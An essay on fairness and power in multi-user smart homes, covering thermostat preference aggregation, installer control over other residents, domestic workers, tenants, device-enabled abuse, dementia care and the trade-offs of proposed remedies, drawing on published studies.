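Suppose Nora wants the living room at 20°C, her partner Sam wants 18, and her mother, who is staying for the winter, wants 25. The house could use the mean, which is 21, or the median (the middle value), which is 20. MIT AgeLab's *Some design considerations for smart home technologies* warns that a thermostat leaves most people dissatisfied whether it follows one user or the average. Here the mean gives nobody exactly what they want, while the median suits Nora but leaves the room five degrees colder than her mother wants.

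The mean also rewards exaggeration, as the table shows.

| What Nora's mother claims to want | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 25°C (the truth) | 21°C | 20°C |
| 31°C | 23°C | 20°C |
| 37°C | 25°C | 20°C |

She gets the 25 degrees she wants by claiming to want 37. Under the median, it matters only that her claim is warmer than Nora's, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. She could change the result only by claiming less than 20, which would make the room colder. Sam can't gain by exaggerating either. Everyone can therefore safely tell the truth, as long as each person likes the room less the further it is from their ideal temperature.

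A real thermostat wouldn't accept 37. If it accepts anything from 10 to 30, Nora's mother can claim 30 and raise the mean to 22.7. Sam can then claim 10, which lowers it to 20. That is the median anyway, but the house now has two false profiles, and it might cool Sam's study to 10 degrees when he is alone in it.

Exaggeration matters less in a large group. In an office with 31 people, someone who overstates their preferred temperature by 12 degrees raises the mean by less than 0.4 degrees. With only two people, there is no middle preference to choose, and if the house averages their requests, each can move the temperature closer to what they want by exaggerating.

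The median also ignores how much a temperature bothers people. If 20 degrees made Nora's mother ill, the median would still be 20. Taking this into account requires a measure of discomfort, which can also be unfair. Mozer's heating formula multiplied discomfort by a person's wage, so the discomfort of a retired woman with no wage would count for nothing.

The same person can also lose every time. For *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues visited 21 Taiwanese families and interviewed 46 parents and children about how they use energy. In one family, the husband capped the water heater at 42°C, which suited him and their child, but his wife preferred 50°C. She would raise the limit and he would lower it again, and sometimes she found out only after she had undressed. If the heater were set to the median of the three preferences, she would get 42°C for every shower. Since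 people can shower one at a time, the family needed an easy way to change the temperature for each person rather than a compromise, though her husband would still have thought the hotter water wasteful.

Another mother in the study, Melissa, had two sons who needed different amounts of cooling. She gave one a thin blanket and the other a thick one, and let the warmer boy point a fan at himself until he fell asleep, when she turned it towards the floor. A system that controlled only the air conditioning could not have kept both boys comfortable.

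Both the mean and the median leave out anyone without a profile. Suppose Sam's sister comes to stay and would like 23 degrees. Counting her would raise the mean from 21 to 21.5 and the median from 20 to 21.5, but without a profile she changes neither. A cleaner who spends every Tuesday in the house may go uncounted for years.

### The person who set it up

In most households, one person buys the devices, links them to an account and chooses the rules, rather than calculating a mean or median of what everyone prefers. The others live with the result. Household members' positions differ roughly as follows.

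| Person | What they can usually change | What makes it hard to object |
|---|---|---|
| Installer | Everything, including other people's access | Little, since the settings are their own |
| Other adult resident | Whatever the installer has shared | They may need the installer's phone or help |
| Child | Some switches and voice commands | Parents make the rules |
| Guest | Whatever has a visible switch | They don't know the rules and leave soon |
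| Domestic worker | Devices needed for the job | They could lose the job |
| Tenant | Whatever the landlord allows | Leaving means finding another home |

In 2019, Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner published a study of 18 people in homes with several users. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022) reports that they found smart homes mirrored existing power relations in the household, such as those between parents and children. The people who ran the devices, whom Geeng and Roesner called drivers, could use more of the functions than anyone else. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) adds that the drivers were usually men and more interested in the devices, and that the others relied on them to make changes.

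Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the two roles pilots and passengers. They ran an online survey through Amazon Mechanical Turk and held one-hour interviews, and found that the split was common in homes with several users. The interviews suggested that a smart home reflects its pilot's values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their own routines.

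Some passengers in the Taiwanese families had limited control over the devices in their homes. Heather could change the air conditioning schedule only on her husband's phone. Another father, Tyler, sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't turn on the lights through the voice assistant in the morning. She thought the assistant was broken. In a third family, the smart speaker recognized eight-year-old Henry's speech best and his mother's worst, so she asked him to repeat her commands.

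Heather's husband may well agree to every change she asks for, but on Pettit's view of freedom she still depends on his goodwill, as Xcel's customers depended on the company's restraint. A couple can settle this in ways that a customer and a utility can't, but Heather should be able to cool a bedroom without first having to work this out with her husband.

Tyler told the researchers, "The best way is no communication. I just use smart devices." Automation can spare a family some arguments, but it may do so by enforcing one person's preference every day. It can also create work for someone else. Ashley's husband had automated the air conditioning in their daughter's room, but the girl fell asleep at a different time each night, so Ashley had to wait until then to start the shut-off timer by hand. When Ashley forgot, her husband found the air conditioner running in the morning and sent her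 a reminder.

Hong and colleagues found that fathers more often configured devices, while mothers more often dealt with the exceptions. The study included only families with a child aged 7 to 12 and some experience of smart devices, so it can't show how common this is, even in Taiwan.

Children are a special case because parents are entitled to overrule them, for example by not letting a seven-year-old control the locks. But parents usually enforce their rules with some discretion, which software may lack. One mother, Melissa, punished her sons for leaving lights on by forbidding them to turn on the lights at night, which frightened them. She could relent if she heard one of them crying, but an automated rule that blocked the lamp until morning would keep it off even then.

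### People who work or rent in someone else's smart home

A domestic worker may spend more waking hours in a house than its owners and still have no say in how it runs. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK, all of whom were concerned about smart cameras in their employers' homes. Some cameras could detect a baby's cry, and workers feared that employers would use the records to judge how quickly they responded. One worker was holding a crying baby when the camera turned to face her. She had also found a previous worker's name stored on a device and wondered what information it would keep about her.

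These workers had often agreed to the monitoring only formally. Several felt unable to refuse a placement because they might lose the job, endanger their visa or end up on an agency's blacklist. A contract might mention "CCTV" without explaining that the cameras also analysed behaviour. But many also saw benefits. One pointed out that a recording could settle a disagreement between her and a child about what had happened. The researchers didn't interview employers or inspect the devices, so the study is better evidence of how workers experience monitoring than of what the cameras recorded.

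Interviews in Jordan suggest that a right to object under a data protection law does little for workers who can't leave their employer. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compared 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 from 2025, after the country had passed such a law. Under Jordan's sponsorship system, migrant domestic workers can't resign, change employers or leave the country without their employer's written approval. The law made people more aware of privacy, but it was unclear how it applied inside private homes, and hardly anybody checked whether households followed it. Households that had justified monitoring as a security measure now also described it as legal. The interviews can't show that the law increased monitoring, because smart devices were spreading at the same time.

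Tenants can usually get away from an automated system in their home, but only by moving house. *On the Principle of Accountability* mentions landlords who can read transcripts from smart speakers or watch camera footage remotely. If a landlord keeps the administrator's account, a tenant can pay for the heating without being able to control it or see who does. If nobody resets the devices between tenants, a former tenant may still be able to control heating that the new tenant pays for.

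### Control through heating and light

Some people use these powers to hurt the people they live with. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) describes earlier research on abusers who controlled the temperature, hot water and lighting to exert power over others in the home. Apthorpe et al. (2022), who studied how connected devices affect relationships, also mention their use by domestic abusers. An abusive partner doesn't need technical skill for this, because he can use the account he set up for the family. He can turn off the heating from another city, and may still be able to months after moving out.

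How common this is remains uncertain. A survey would have to separate abuse from ordinary quarrels over the thermostat. Victims may not know that the abuse is happening. Tyler's wife blamed a faulty assistant when her husband had disabled the control, and a woman whose lights go out at night might also blame a fault. People who do know may be afraid to answer a survey at home. A low survey figure would therefore be weak evidence that the abuse is rare.

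Earlier research that He and colleagues summarise found that survivors of domestic violence have trouble detecting and stopping abuse through smart devices, because the devices are hard to understand, several people may own them, and legal and practical support is weak. Removing the abuser's access can also be dangerous, since he may notice at once and retaliate. A victim may reasonably leave a device alone until she has somewhere safe to go, and an outsider could easily mistake this for acceptance.

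### When a resident can't always consent

Suppose Nora's aunt Ruth has dementia and lives alone. She is clear-headed most mornings and often confused by evening. A system could cut off the gas if she leaves a pan on the stove, lock the front door at night and alert Nora if Ruth falls.

Ruth may be able to authorise some of this herself. England's Mental Capacity Act, for example, treats capacity as the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. At ten in the morning, Ruth might understand the gas cut-off, particularly if she remembers burning a pan, but be unable to weigh up whether a care company should receive her movement data. A legally authorised representative, perhaps Nora, could then make that decision for her. But Nora will sleep better if the door is locked, so she has to take care to consider what Ruth would want and what would be good for Ruth.

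Ruth could help by recording her wishes in advance. She might accept the gas cut-off but rule out a camera in the bathroom. This is a Ulysses arrangement, but Ruth has to guess what she will want after her illness has changed her. If she wrote that she would accept a locked door so that she could keep living at home, and now pulls at the handle in tears every evening, her earlier permission is a poor reason to ignore her distress. Her advance wishes seem to deserve more weight when they express lasting convictions, such as a dislike of being filmed, than when they predict what will upset her.

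Even when Ruth can't give full consent, she can show whether she is willing to go along with something. Carers call this assent, and they have to keep checking for it. Software could record how often she tries the door, but as with Nora's corrections to her lights, a drop might only mean she has given up, so someone who knows her has to visit to find out.

Whether such a system is worth the control it takes away depends on the alternative. *eFRIEND* (Jones, Hara and Augusto) cites a 2011 study in which older people didn't feel watched by technology in their homes and valued it for postponing a move to an institution. A care home may decide when Ruth eats, when she goes to bed and who comes into her room, so a house that controls only her stove and door could leave her with far more say. But relatives can misuse this comparison by presenting the care home as the only other option when a daily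 visit from a carer would do. In *Strangers in the Room* (2020), people were most willing to use smart devices when the purpose was to help elderly relatives become self-sufficient again, though the relatives themselves might not accept the devices.

Jones and colleagues want designers to put users' safety first at all times and to follow the principle that "the user is in command and the computer obeys". Designers can't always do both when Ruth opens her front door at two in the morning. Say she goes out on 21 nights a year, 20 times to sit in the garden and once to walk towards a main road. A lock prevents all 21 outings and could trap her in a fire unless it releases automatically. An alarm allows the 20 harmless ones, but it wakes Nora 21 times and might bring her too late on the night Ruth heads for the road. A fence with a secure gate would let Ruth use the garden without anyone having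 to predict where she is going, but it costs more than a smart lock and doesn't help if she lives on the fourth floor.

Technology can also make it harder to stay in charge. Van Hoof, Kort and colleagues warned in *Ambient intelligence, ethics and privacy* (2007) that older users were having to put more and more effort into keeping personal control in such homes. Ruth may manage a familiar light switch for years after she can no longer use an app.

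### What the remedies cost

Researchers have proposed many ways to give the other people in a home more say. *Privacy Perspectives and Practices of Chinese Smart Home Product Teams* (2025) lists guest profiles, notifications, dashboards, lens covers and ways for people to state and negotiate their preferences. All of them take some effort or money, and a few can harm the people they are meant to protect.

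Physical controls help the widest range of people. A guest can use a dial without an account, and Ruth can use one without learning anything new. When the network failed in Tyler's home, his family had to go back to manual control. But manual controls can interfere with automation. In another of the Taiwanese families, a visiting grandmother turned off the air conditioner by hand, and the others didn't learn that its schedule had stopped working until the room got hot. A switch that sends a signal instead of cutting the power could avoid this, but would cost more. A dial that anyone can turn also lets Sam and Nora's mother resume their argument, and lets a toddler change the setting.

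Separate accounts can give each person different powers. A babysitter, for example, might be able to turn on the lights but not delete recordings. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, built a prototype with such controls and had seven households try it for a month. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* reports that people ignored the controls partly because they were complicated to set up and partly because they trusted one another. But people who volunteer to test an app together probably get on better than most. Accounts also have to work across different companies' apps. In *Control in Context* (2026), a participant complains that if he adds a routine in one app, his wife can't change it.

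Accounts also reduce people's anonymity somewhat. The house can count Sam's sister's wish for 23 degrees only if it records that she is there and what temperature she likes. She may prefer to use a blanket and keep that information private.

Visible notices are easy to provide, and they matter to people who work in a home. The same survey describes an interview study of 25 nannies, who expected cameras but wanted their employers to tell them beforehand. Hong and colleagues suggest that the system should also show whose comfort a rule serves, who changed it and why. With that information, Tyler's wife would have known that her assistant wasn't broken. They also suggest that default settings should expire unless the household confirms them. But reading notices takes time, and a notice doesn't give a nanny the power to refuse. In an abusive home, a record of who changed the heating and when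 would also help the abuser monitor his partner. Showing the current rule without the names would be safer, but would make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

The last remedy is to limit what one administrator can do. Manufacturers could prevent anyone from disabling wall switches remotely, or from turning the heating below 16 degrees while someone is home. They could also require a second adult to approve rules that affect the whole house. Approval takes time, and if the two disagree, the existing rule stays, which favours whoever made it. An abusive partner could also force the other to approve. Fixed limits avoid these problems because the victim doesn't have to refuse the abuser anything, but they also block some legitimate uses. If a rule protected every resident's control of the stove, Nora couldn't cut off Ruth's gas remotely. Manufacturers would therefore need an exception for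 carers and a way to check who qualifies.

An administrator's access could also expire after, say, two months away from the home. This would shut out a former partner or a landlord, but only after those two months. Someone who looks after a parent from abroad would need another person in the home to renew their access.
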